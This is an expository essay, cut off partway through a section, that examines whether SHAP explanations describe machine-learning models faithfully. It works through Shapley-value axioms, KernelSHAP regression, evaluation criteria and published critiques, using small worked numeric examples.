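# Are SHAP explanations faithful to the models they explain?

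## SHAP values, faithfulness and the two completeness tests

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Such a model takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a number. For instance, a bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return the probability that the applicant will default. In a large neural network or an ensemble of decision trees, the learned function is too big for anyone to read. People who need to explain a prediction therefore often run a separate procedure after training, which leaves the model unchanged and describes one prediction at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP as such a procedure in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It splits a prediction into a base value, which is roughly the model's average output, and one signed contribution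 per feature.

Whether those contributions describe the model correctly matters when people act on them. In the United States, a creditor who rejects an applicant must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires them to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed choosing these reasons with a method closely related to SHAP. According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the procedure divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among groups of related features, then reports the groups with the largest shares. If the shares misdescribe the model, the applicant gets a letter with the wrong reasons and cannot tell from the letter that they are wrong.

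### From a prediction to contributions

Lundberg and Lee begin with the observation that a simple model is its own best explanation. A complex one needs a stand-in. They call the stand-in the explanation model and define it as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". In SHAP the stand-in has a very plain form:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

The sum runs over the M features. Each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is removed, φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and φ₀ is the base value. Because z records only whether a feature such as income is present, and not its value, the function g applies to only one applicant. It gives an output for each of the 2ᴹ combinations of present and removed features for that applicant.

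In cooperative game theory, a coalition is a group of players who work together. Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how players should share the proceeds of joint work when the proceeds depend on who takes part. His answer requires knowing what every possible coalition would earn without the other players. In SHAP, the players are features, and a coalition is a set of features that stay present while the rest are removed. The value function, written v(S), gives the model's output when only the features in the coalition S are present.

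Most trained models need a value for every feature and cannot run with some missing. One older method, Shapley regression values, avoids this by training a new model for every subset of the features, but that takes a lot of computation, and the explanation no longer concerns a single model. SHAP keeps the trained model and fills in the missing values. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. To make this practical to compute, they offer the simplifying assumption that the features are independent, so that the missing values can be drawn from a set of reference inputs, called the background data, regardless of the values of the features in S. The base value is v(∅), the expected output with every feature removed.

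With a value function in hand, the Shapley value follows. Let the features arrive one at a time in random order, starting from the empty coalition. Credit each feature with the change in v at the moment it arrives. Its contribution is the average of that credit over all possible orders. Written as a sum over coalitions instead of orders, this is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

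where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The factor in front of it looks forbidding, but Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give it a simple reading: it is the probability that, in a random order of arrival, exactly the members of S come before i.

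Along any one order, the credits add up to the difference between v(∅) and the model's output, because each step begins where the previous one ended. The averages therefore add up to the same difference. So the base value and the contributions sum to the model's output for the explained input, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

Computing the exact sum requires the value of all 2ᴹ coalitions, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, users rely on approximations. KernelSHAP works for any model and estimates the contributions by a weighted linear regression over a sample of coalitions. DeepSHAP is faster but works only on neural networks, where it passes contributions backwards through the layers.

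A small case from Lundberg and Lee shows the arithmetic. A model gives a patient a sickness score from two features, fever and cough. The score is 2 if the patient has both symptoms, 5 if the patient has exactly one of them, and 0 if the patient has neither. The patient to explain has both, so the output is 2. Let removing a symptom mean that the patient does not have it. Two features can arrive in only two orders:

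| Order of arrival | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Cough, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each symptom gets a contribution of 1. The formula gives the same result. For fever, the two coalitions are the empty one and the one that holds only cough, each with weight ½, so the contribution is ½ · 5 + ½ · (−3) = 1. Local accuracy also holds, since the base value plus the two contributions is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, the model's score when both symptoms are present. But neither symptom ever changes the score by 1. Adding a symptom raises the score by 5 if the other is absent and lowers it by 3 if the other is present, and the contribution is the average of those two effects.

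The result also depends on how we treat a removed symptom. Suppose we treat it as unknown rather than absent, and the background data contain the four possible patients in equal numbers. The base value is then the average of 0, 5, 5 and 2, which is 3. Knowing only that the patient has a fever gives an expected score of 3.5, the average of 5 and 2. Adding fever first therefore raises the score by 0.5, while adding it after cough changes the score by 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. Fever's contribution is the average of the two, −0.5, and by symmetry so is cough's. The model and the patient are the same as before, but both symptoms now lower the score instead of raising it. Both sets of contributions are correct Shapley values and add up properly (here, 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2).

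### What faithfulness means

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes how the model behaves. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two does real harm. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on grounds that the model never used and has no reason to doubt them.

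Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. They also reject the idea that an explanation must be faithful if it helps people do their job. In their counterexample, a system highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers.

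The sickness score comes from a study by Lundberg and Lee. They described the score to people recruited online, asked them to divide the credit for its output between the two symptoms, and took the most common answer among 30 participants. Across this task and a second one, about three men sharing a cash prize, people agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with two rival methods, LIME and DeepLIFT. Jacovi and Goldberg list the paper among those that blur plausibility and faithfulness, which is partly fair. Their main objection to human judges does not quite apply here, because these participants knew the whole model, which has only four cases. But the study measured how people like to share out credit, and an explanation that matches the popular way of sharing may still be a poor guide to what the score does for a patient who only has a cough.

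Papers also differ on what an explanation should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg write of the model's "true reasoning process", while Shanklin and colleagues write of its behaviour for a particular input. For SHAP, "behaviour" is the safer word, because exact Shapley values depend on the model only through its outputs for the various coalitions. Two networks with different weights that compute the same function therefore receive identical contributions, and someone who wants to know which internal computation produced a score needs another tool. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that much of the literature assumes that models that always make the same predictions also reason alike. A reader who doubts this assumption will not accept that SHAP is faithful to a reasoning process, however well it does on tests of behaviour.

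Jacovi and Goldberg make a good case for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it will misrepresent the model on some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample to an explanation method can therefore expect to find one, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider a literature made up of such counterexamples unproductive. It is more useful to know how far an explanation departs from the model, for which models, and on which inputs.

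### Gilpin and colleagues' evaluation scheme

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) offers a way to sort the tests people use to measure how far an explanation departs from the model. It rates explanations on two scales, interpretability and completeness. Interpretability is how well a person can understand the description, given what that person knows. Completeness is how accurately the description captures how the system works, and an explanation is more complete if it lets someone predict the system's behavior in more cases.

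The more complete an explanation is, the harder it tends to be to understand. The full list of a neural network's parameters and operations is a perfectly complete explanation of it. For ResNet, a common image classifier, that means about 50 million parameters and some 10 billion arithmetic operations per image, and nobody would learn anything from reading them. A single sentence is easy to understand but predicts very little. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to present a simplified description to win trust if users cannot see its limits. They want researchers to report how much accuracy a method loses at each level of simplicity.

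Their survey finds four kinds of evaluation in use:

- Completeness compared to the original model. A proxy model, meaning a simpler model that imitates the original, can be judged "according to how closely it approximates the original model being explained".
- Completeness as measured on a substitute task. Some explanations describe not the model's decisions themselves but "some other attribute that can be evaluated". A map of which pixels a network is sensitive to, for example, can be compared with a brute-force measurement, in which the researcher covers one part of the image after another and records how much the output moves.
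- Ability to detect models with biases. The researcher trains some models that rely on a known pattern and others that ignore it, and checks whether the explanation tells them apart.
- Human evaluation. People judge whether the explanation is reasonable, or try to predict the model's behaviour with its help.

Jacovi and Goldberg explain why judgements of whether an explanation is reasonable measure plausibility, so these judgements cannot settle whether SHAP is faithful. Bias detection can, because the researcher knows in advance what the model relies on, but for SHAP this means using a substitute task with a planted answer. The assessment of SHAP's faithfulness therefore depends mostly on the two completeness tests.

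Gilpin and colleagues' treatment of SHAP's relatives suggests that both completeness tests fit SHAP. They class LIME as a proxy model. It fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered versions of an input, so anyone can run the linear model and compare its output with the original's. They class DeepLIFT, which traces the difference between an input and a reference input back through a network, as a salience map, a display of the parts of the input that matter most. KernelSHAP builds on LIME and DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, but both estimate the same Shapley values, which can serve either purpose. With these values, g predicts an output for every coalition, which one can check against v(S). Most users plot the values as a bar chart, which serves as a map of the features the model responds to, and one can check that map against measured responses.

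The proxy test is fair to SHAP because SHAP's explanation is presented as an approximation of the model, and the test measures the error of that approximation. One might object that users look at the bars and never compute g. The survey *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lends this some support. It separates explanations that can produce an output from lists of feature scores. Such a list does not by itself provide a way to predict anything, according to the survey, so measures of how well one function fits another do not apply to it. But SHAP's definition also includes the rule for adding up the scores, and the survey brings in Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy when it discusses explanations that predict outputs.

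The two tests can disagree. In the sickness example, SHAP ranks fever and cough equally, which is correct because the model treats them identically, but the same explanation does much worse as a proxy for the model. Shanklin and colleagues show that such conflicts are common across the field, using three established measures of faithfulness. Infidelity measures how well the contributions predict changes in the output when the input changes. Sufficiency measures whether the top features alone are enough to keep the prediction up, and comprehensiveness measures whether deleting those features brings it down. For each pair of measures, they construct a case in which one scores explanation A above explanation B and the other ranks them the opposite way. They argue that these conflicts arise because the general demand that an explanation be accurate doesn't specify what the numbers should convey,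 and each measure interprets it differently. They don't attribute the conflicts to measurement error. A score on either completeness test is therefore evidence about one use of SHAP, and a user who only wants a ranking may not care that the proxy is poor.

"Completeness" also has a second, much weaker meaning in the SHAP literature. Sarpong and Commey, like many others, use "completeness" and "efficiency" as names for local accuracy, the rule that the contributions add up to the output. An author who writes that SHAP satisfies completeness usually means only this. In the sickness example, the two contributions must sum to 2. The Shapley answer of 1 and 1 satisfies the rule, but so do 2 and 0, or 50 and −48. With M features, the rule gives one equation for M unknowns, and it applies to a single input for which the model's output is already known. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise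 relevance propagation, three other ways of attributing a network's output to its inputs, also satisfy versions of the rule but distribute the total differently. Completeness in Gilpin and colleagues' sense concerns anticipating the model's behavior in situations other than the one explained, and contributions that add up correctly for one input cannot guarantee that.

There are three main positions on whether SHAP explanations are faithful. Lundberg and Lee's work supports the view that SHAP is faithful by construction, since Shapley values are the only additive contributions that meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Critics answer that even exact Shapley values misdescribe what many models do. The third position is that the question has no answer until one specifies what removing a feature means. This is close to Sarpong and Commey's thesis that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

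## The case that SHAP is faithful by construction

The claim that SHAP is faithful by construction rests on two theorems from 2017. Lundberg and Lee argue that a good explanation should have three properties, and that Shapley values are the only additive contributions with all three. They also show that these values solve a regression on the model's outputs. Anyone who accepts these properties then has no reason to prefer another additive method, and can call SHAP's explanation the best additive approximation.

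### Three properties and one solution

Let f be the model, x the input to explain, v the value function, and φᵢ(f, x) the contribution of feature i. The properties are:

- Local accuracy: f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ(f, x), with φ₀ = v(∅).
- Missingness: if feature i is missing from the input x itself, then φᵢ(f, x) = 0.
- Consistency: let f and f′ be two models with value functions v and v′. If v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every coalition S without i, then φᵢ(f′, x) ≥ φᵢ(f, x).

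Missingness matters only for inputs with gaps, such as a failed measurement. Every method Lundberg and Lee compare already satisfies missingness, and they include it because they need it to apply results from game theory to explanations.

Consistency does more to make SHAP faithful, because it ties a feature's contribution to its effect on the model's output. Suppose a bank retrains its loan-default model, and in the new version an applicant's low income adds at least as much to the predicted risk as before, whichever other features are present. Income's contribution then cannot fall. Without this property, a method could give income a smaller contribution in the model that relies on it more.

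Theorem 1 in Lundberg and Lee states that, for a given way of removing features, exactly one additive explanation has all three properties, and its contributions are the Shapley values. Any other additive method, including LIME with its usual settings, must therefore violate local accuracy, consistency or both. DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy and missingness, so it violates consistency wherever its contributions differ from the Shapley values.

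SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which Shapley derived in 1953 from four conditions on how to divide a game's total among its players. The players' payoffs add up to the total (efficiency), interchangeable players receive equal payoffs (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything receives nothing (the dummy condition). Under the fourth condition, additivity, a player's payoff in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's payoffs in each.

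Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied this result to single predictions of any classifier. Earlier general methods hid one feature at a time and recorded the change in the prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show that this fails on the expression 1 OR 1, where hiding either input leaves the answer at 1, so each looks irrelevant even though together they determine the answer. They instead considered every subset of features. With both inputs hidden, and 0 and 1 equally likely for each, the expected answer is ¾. The Shapley value divides the remaining ¼ equally, giving each input ⅛.

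They argue that efficiency, symmetry and the dummy condition together ensure that the contributions reflect any effect the features have on the output, which is close to claiming that the explanations are faithful.

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) defends the Shapley value for explaining decisions such as loans and predictive policing. The paper accepts Shapley's other conditions but says additivity "makes little intuitive sense" for this purpose. It relies instead on a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young, who replaced additivity and the dummy condition with monotonicity and kept efficiency and symmetry. Monotonicity means that a player whose effect rises or stays the same in every coalition must not receive less.

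Datta and colleagues illustrate consistency with a person who receives reports on two loan applications. If gender had a consistently larger effect on one decision, the report on that decision should show a larger influence for gender. Consistency is Young's monotonicity applied to models, and Theorem 1 adapts his result. But Datta and colleagues call the Shapley value "one of many reasonable ways" of measuring influence, and they review two others from the study of voting power.

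### Why the conditions leave one answer

A variant of the sickness score shows how the conditions fix the contributions. Let the score be 5 for fever alone, 3 for cough alone, 2 for both and 0 for neither, and let removing a symptom mean that the patient does not have it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko split a prediction into separate effects and interactions. Here fever adds 5, cough adds 3, and having both adds −6, which gives 5 + 3 − 6 = 2. We can build the model from these parts and work out the contributions for a patient with both symptoms:

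1. Start with a model that has only the joint part, so that the patient scores −6. Fever and cough are interchangeable in this model, so each gets −3.
2. Add the 5 points for fever. Cough's effect in every coalition is the same as before. Consistency therefore allows its contribution neither to fall nor to rise, and it stays at −3. The output is now −1, so local accuracy gives fever 2.
3. Add the 3 points for cough. By the same reasoning fever stays at 2. The output is now 2, which leaves 0 for cough.

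The Shapley values are the only pair of numbers that meets the conditions. Fever changes the score by 5 if it is added first and by −1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. Cough changes the score by 3 or −3, so its Shapley value is 0. The same reasoning works for any number of features. A feature outside some part keeps the contribution it had before we added that part. Features that belong to every part are interchangeable, so they share the remainder equally.

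Adding cough always raises or lowers the score by 3 points, but these changes average to 0, so cough gets the same contribution as a feature that never changes the output. This limits Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that the contributions reflect any effect.

The first step of the construction used symmetry, which is not among the three properties. Lundberg and Lee thought it redundant because they believed consistency implies it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that consistency does not imply symmetry. Its counterexample credits each feature with the effect of adding it in one fixed order, instead of averaging over all orders. The credits still add up, missing features still get nothing, and consistency holds because each credit is a single such effect.

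He applies this rule to a model that returns 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either one alone, and 3 with both. The rule gives one feature 2 and the other 1, although they are interchangeable. The Shapley value gives each 1.5.

The theorem therefore needs symmetry as a fourth condition, and van Batenburg uses Young's theorem to prove the corrected version. He also finds that the formula in Theorem 1 fails when the input has missing features. In his three-feature example with one feature missing, the contributions and base value sum to 1, but the model's output is 2. Counting only coalitions of the features that the input has fixes this error.

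These corrections barely weaken the defenders' case, since few people would object to giving equal credit to features that a model treats alike. But the uncorrected version is still in use. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) lists the three properties, omits symmetry, and cites Lundberg and Lee for the conclusion that the three lead to the Shapley value.

### What the axioms buy

Some of the conditions, or axioms, tie an explanation to the model more closely than others. Suppose a method divided the gap between the base value and the output equally among all features. The contributions would add up, interchangeable features would get equal credit, and additivity would hold. But a feature the model never used would get as much credit as the most important one. Consistency and Shapley's dummy condition both rule this method out. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement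 Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) treats the dummy condition as a consequence of efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but on the usual definitions equal division is a counterexample.

The dummy condition is perhaps the most valuable of Shapley's four for faithfulness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states it in terms of the model, so that a feature's contribution is zero if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. An auditor checking whether a model uses an applicant's sex would want that guarantee. Whether SHAP provides it depends on the method used to remove features.

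Defenders also value the axioms because they make a method easier to judge. Van Batenburg points out that a user who finds the axioms reasonable has a reason to use the Shapley formula, even without following it in detail. Sarpong and Commey add that an axiom is a theorem about the method, so it holds for every dataset and model, while a good benchmark score for one network may not carry over to the next. They also think axioms help when two methods disagree about a prediction. In their view, asking which method is correct is usually unproductive, but users can compare which axioms each method satisfies and choose a method on that basis.

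*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the axioms give SHAP a principled basis that heuristic methods lack. It extends the uniqueness result to models with several outputs, such as a classifier that scores an image for each of ten digits. Any rule that satisfies the Shapley axioms must explain each output separately, so a method that explains the outputs jointly violates at least one axiom.

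This is a good defence of SHAP against methods whose settings have no stated justification, but a weaker defence of its faithfulness. If choosing a method means choosing axioms, as Sarpong and Commey hold, users can learn from the uniqueness theorem what follows from their choice. They still need a separate reason to think that contributions satisfying those axioms describe what the model does.

### KernelSHAP as a fit to the model

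The regression theorem offers such a reason. It starts from LIME, the proxy method that KernelSHAP builds on. Running LIME requires choosing how to measure the error of the linear fit, how much weight to give each altered version of the input, and how heavily to penalise complicated explanations. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's developers made these choices heuristically. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), their earlier version of the argument, presented Shapley values as a way to base such choices on axioms.

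Theorem 2 in the 2017 paper gives the choices that lead to Shapley values. They are squared error, no penalty, and a weight for each coalition S that depends only on its size:

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

Here M is the number of features and C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions with as many members as S. This weighting is the Shapley kernel, and it gives KernelSHAP its name. Take a default model with four features: income, debts, payment history and the age of the applicant's bank account. With every coalition included, the procedure has five steps:

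1. List all 16 coalitions of the four features.
2. Compute v(S) for each, filling in the removed features from the background data.
3. Weight the 14 coalitions that are neither empty nor full:

| Features present | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

4. Treat the empty and the full coalition separately. The formula divides by zero for both, which amounts to an infinite weight, so the explanation must match the model exactly there. This gives two constraints: φ₀ = v(∅), and φ₀ plus the four contributions equals f(x).
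5. Among all contributions that meet the constraints, choose those that minimise the sum of π(S) · [v(S) − g(S)]² over the other 14 coalitions, where g(S) is the base value plus the contributions of the features in S.

In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) write out the regression's solution in closed form and confirm that it equals the Shapley values when the regression uses every coalition rather than a sample.

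We can see why the two agree by comparing two features. Suppose the regression has found its minimum, and we move a little credit from debts to income. The total stays the same, so both constraints still hold. The predictions also stay the same for any coalition that contains both features or neither. The only predictions that change are for coalitions with exactly one of the two, and these come in pairs: some set T of the remaining features together with income, and the same T together with debts. Both members of a pair have the same size and hence the same weight. At the minimum a tiny shift cannot reduce the error, which requires that

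φ(income) − φ(debts) = the weighted average of v(T ∪ {income}) − v(T ∪ {debts})

over the four possible sets T. The weights are 1/4 when T is empty, 1/8 when it holds only payment history or only account age, and 1/4 when it holds both. Dividing by their sum, ¾, turns them into 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so each size of T counts for one third.

Subtracting the Shapley formula for debts from the one for income gives the same average with the same weights. The regression and the Shapley formula therefore agree on the difference between any two contributions. They also agree on the total, so they agree on every contribution. The argument works for any M. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the kernel is proportional to 1 / C(M − 2, |S| − 1). This factor gives every size of T the same total weight in the comparison.

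The theorem lets defenders describe SHAP as a fit to the model itself. Every data point in the regression is an output, or an average of outputs, of the model being explained. No person judges the result, and the fit needs neither correct labels nor a second trained model. Lundberg and Lee write that LIME's error term enforces the "faithfulness of the explanation model" to the original. KernelSHAP minimises the same kind of error. In Gilpin and colleagues' terms, SHAP produces a proxy model whose contributions make it as complete as an additive model can be, given the kernel and the two constraints.

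Covert and Lee point out that weightings other than the Shapley kernel yield other recognisable solutions, each the best fit by its own standard. The Shapley kernel gives a coalition with one feature present the same weight as a coalition with one feature removed, so it doesn't favour coalitions close to the applicant's actual data. Lundberg and Lee chose it because it produces contributions with their three properties. The regression therefore can't serve as independent support for those properties, because a critic who rejects them has no reason to accept the kernel.

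The best additive fit may also be poor. For the original sickness score, it predicts 1 when a patient has only a fever, but the actual score is 5.

### The 2017 experiments

One set of Lundberg and Lee's experiments tested how many model evaluations it takes to estimate Shapley values accurately. They explained a single input for each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. For one feature in each tree, they tracked the estimated contribution as the number of model evaluations grew, repeating the estimate 200 times at every sample size. KernelSHAP was more accurate than an older method that samples feature orderings, particularly when it used a penalty that favours explanations with few nonzero contributions. LIME's values sometimes differed considerably from the Shapley values. These results support KernelSHAP as an estimator, but they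 count against LIME only if one already takes Shapley values to be the right answer.

The user studies assumed that a good explanation agrees with the explanations of people who understand the model. Thirty participants divided the credit for the sickness score, and 52 others divided a $5 prize among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The prize was a dollar for each correct answer by the best of them. The first man adds $5 if he arrives before the second and $1 if he arrives after him, so his Shapley value is the average, $3. The second adds $4 or nothing, so his is $2. The third always adds nothing, so his is $0.

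The participants had to divide credit, and Shapley's conditions describe a fair division. Their strong agreement with SHAP therefore suggests that the conditions capture a common sense of fairness, but it does not show that SHAP's explanations are faithful to the model.

Only the digit experiment measured how a model responds to changes in its input. Lundberg and Lee trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and used each method to identify the pixels that led the network to classify an image as an 8 rather than a 3. They masked 20% of the pixels, chosen to turn the 8 into a 3, and recorded the change in the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two digits' probabilities. They report that estimates closer to the Shapley values gave better results over 20 random images.

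This is direct evidence about the original model, because removing pixels that really support the 8 should weaken the network's prediction of an 8. But the evidence is limited to one network, one pair of digits and 20 images. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the two versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised form of the network's last linear layer, while SHAP and LIME explained its final output.

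### What the reviewers objected to

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted Lundberg and Lee's paper and has published the three reviews. All three reviewers praised the theory, but the first called the argument that SHAP values are a superior form of explanation "contentious" and objected that the cases in the user study favoured SHAP.

The reviewer offered a case where SHAP might not match human intuition. A filter in an image network gives a positive output when it detects a certain pattern and zero otherwise. It outputs zero on white noise, so a person might say that no pixel mattered. SHAP may still give positive contributions to pixels that happen to resemble the pattern and negative ones to the rest. This is a fair reply to the user study, which also used human intuition as the standard. The example is less of a problem for faithfulness, because those pixels may well change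 the filter's output in other coalitions.

The same reviewer also raised technical objections. The proof of the regression theorem relied on code that compared KernelSHAP with the classic formula for a specific model. The reviewer had expected the proof to compare the coefficients that each method applies to the coalition outputs, which would have covered every model. A separate algorithm for maximum functions was wrong. With inputs of 10 and 6 and reference values of 9 and 0, the second input can never affect the maximum, yet the algorithm gave it a contribution of 3. The reviewer also complained that the digit experiment left out LIME.

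The second reviewer found local accuracy "too restrictive" and proposed, as a sanity check, that the explanation should return the model itself if the model is already interpretable and its features are only ever 0 or 1. SHAP fails this check. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. A feature with a weight of 2 that is present in half the background data therefore contributes 1 when present. Defenders can answer that SHAP measures a feature's effect relative to its average value, not relative to zero as the weight does. But a user who mistakes the contribution for the weight will underestimate by half how much the model's output changes when the feature goes from 1 to 0.

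The first reviewer later noted that the authors had "addressed my concerns and corrected the issues". The published digit experiment includes LIME, modified to work on single pixels. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) gives the kind of proof the reviewer had wanted. Because the regression and the Shapley formula are both linear in the coalition outputs, it is enough to check that they agree when one coalition has the value 1 and all others have 0. Van Batenburg has since written another full proof.

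The dispute over whether SHAP is superior to other methods is harder to settle by revising the paper. The published user study still consists of two examples, the sickness score and the three men. No reviewer questioned the claim that the symmetry axiom was redundant.

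## The case that Shapley values misdescribe models

Some critics of SHAP take models small enough to check by hand, compute the Shapley values exactly, and still find that the values describe the model poorly. Defenders can blame many bad explanations on the approximations that users rely on, but not these. The critics disagree about the cause.

### Products and other non-additive models

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace the problem to additivity, Shapley's axiom that a player's value in the sum of two games equals the sum of its values in each. They quote a game theory textbook's description of the axiom as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and the dummy condition).

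Kumar and colleagues grant that additive models need the additivity axiom. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is proportional to its weight, as most people would expect. Without additivity, a rule could give unused features nothing and divide the total equally among the rest. If an applicant's income adds 9 points to a linear credit score and debts add 1, this rule credits each with 5, so nobody could tell which matters more. Kumar and colleagues claim that the Shapley value is just as uninformative about models that multiply features instead of adding them.

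Take f = x₁ · x₂, where the two features are independent and both average 0, and explain the input (10, 0.1). The output is 1. If only x₁ is present, the expected output is 10 times the average of x₂, which is 0. If only x₂ is present, it is 0.1 times the average of x₁, again 0, and with neither present it is 0 as well. The expected output moves only when the second feature arrives, whichever that is, so each feature gets half of the output. The same happens at every other input whose product is 1:

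| Input | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Change in output if x₁ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.1, 10) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

When a model multiplies d such features together, each feature's Shapley value is f(x)/d, whatever the feature's own value. Kumar and colleagues want Shapley values to show which change to the data would move the prediction most. But in this example, the effect of raising x₁ by one unit varies by a factor of 100 while the Shapley values stay the same.

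Defenders have several replies. Neither feature achieves anything alone in this model, so equal credit is a fair account of what their presence does. The split also looks less odd in percentages, since raising either feature by 10% raises the output by 10% at every input in the table. And it depends on the averages being exactly 0. If both features average 1, the input (10, 0.1) gets 4.95 for x₁ and −4.95 for x₂, on top of a base value of 1. (Averages of 0 are not exotic, though, because many people standardise their features that way before training a network.)

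Dropping additivity would not change the result either, because Young's theorem derives the Shapley value from monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry. The equal-division rule shows the problem with dropping monotonicity too. If the effect of income grows from 9 points to 19, the share given to the debts rises from 5 to 10, although the effect of the debts has not changed. A critic who wants a different answer for the product has to give up one of Young's three conditions, which are harder to give up than additivity.

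The critics are still right about something narrower, which is that Shapley values don't distinguish interactions from separate effects. If we split the prediction into separate effects and interactions, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko do, the product has no separate effects at (10, 0.1) and one interaction of 1. The Shapley value splits this interaction equally between the two features and reports each half in the same form as a separate effect. A model in which each feature simply adds 0.5 would get the same explanation, so a reader could not tell the two models apart from it. How much information Shapley values lose this way on trained models has to be measured.

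Kumar and colleagues also question whether credit should be divided at all when one condition is necessary. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, beetles grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, people prefer to explain its wings by the temperature, because it needs only one of the mutations. For such a beetle, if removing a condition means making it absent, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The necessary condition therefore gets most of the credit, and the remaining objection is about the kind of explanation people prefer, which is a question of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

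### Relevance defined by logic

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, measure SHAP against a definition of feature relevance from formal logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set must also be irreducible, meaning that removing any feature from it loses the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

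One of their classifiers is (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃). We can read it as a rule for loans, in which the bank judges existing customers by their payment record and new applicants by their savings:

| Existing customer (x₁) | Clean record (x₂) | Savings (x₃) | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
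| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Consider an existing customer with missed payments and some savings, the row (1, 0, 1). The bank rejects the application. Being a customer with a bad record guarantees this, and no other irreducible set does, so savings are irrelevant. To get their Shapley value, Huang and Marques-Silva treat all eight rows as equally likely and average over the rows that match the known features:

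| Known before savings | Expected output before | Expected output after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Customer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Bad record | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes add up to 1/8, so SHAP assigns credit to a feature that played no part in the rejection. The opposite error occurs in the last row of the truth table, where an existing customer with a clean record and savings gets the loan. Being a customer is relevant, because together with the clean record it guarantees approval. But learning that the applicant is a customer raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 if only the record is known, and lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if only the savings are known. These effects cancel, so the Shapley value of being a customer is 0.

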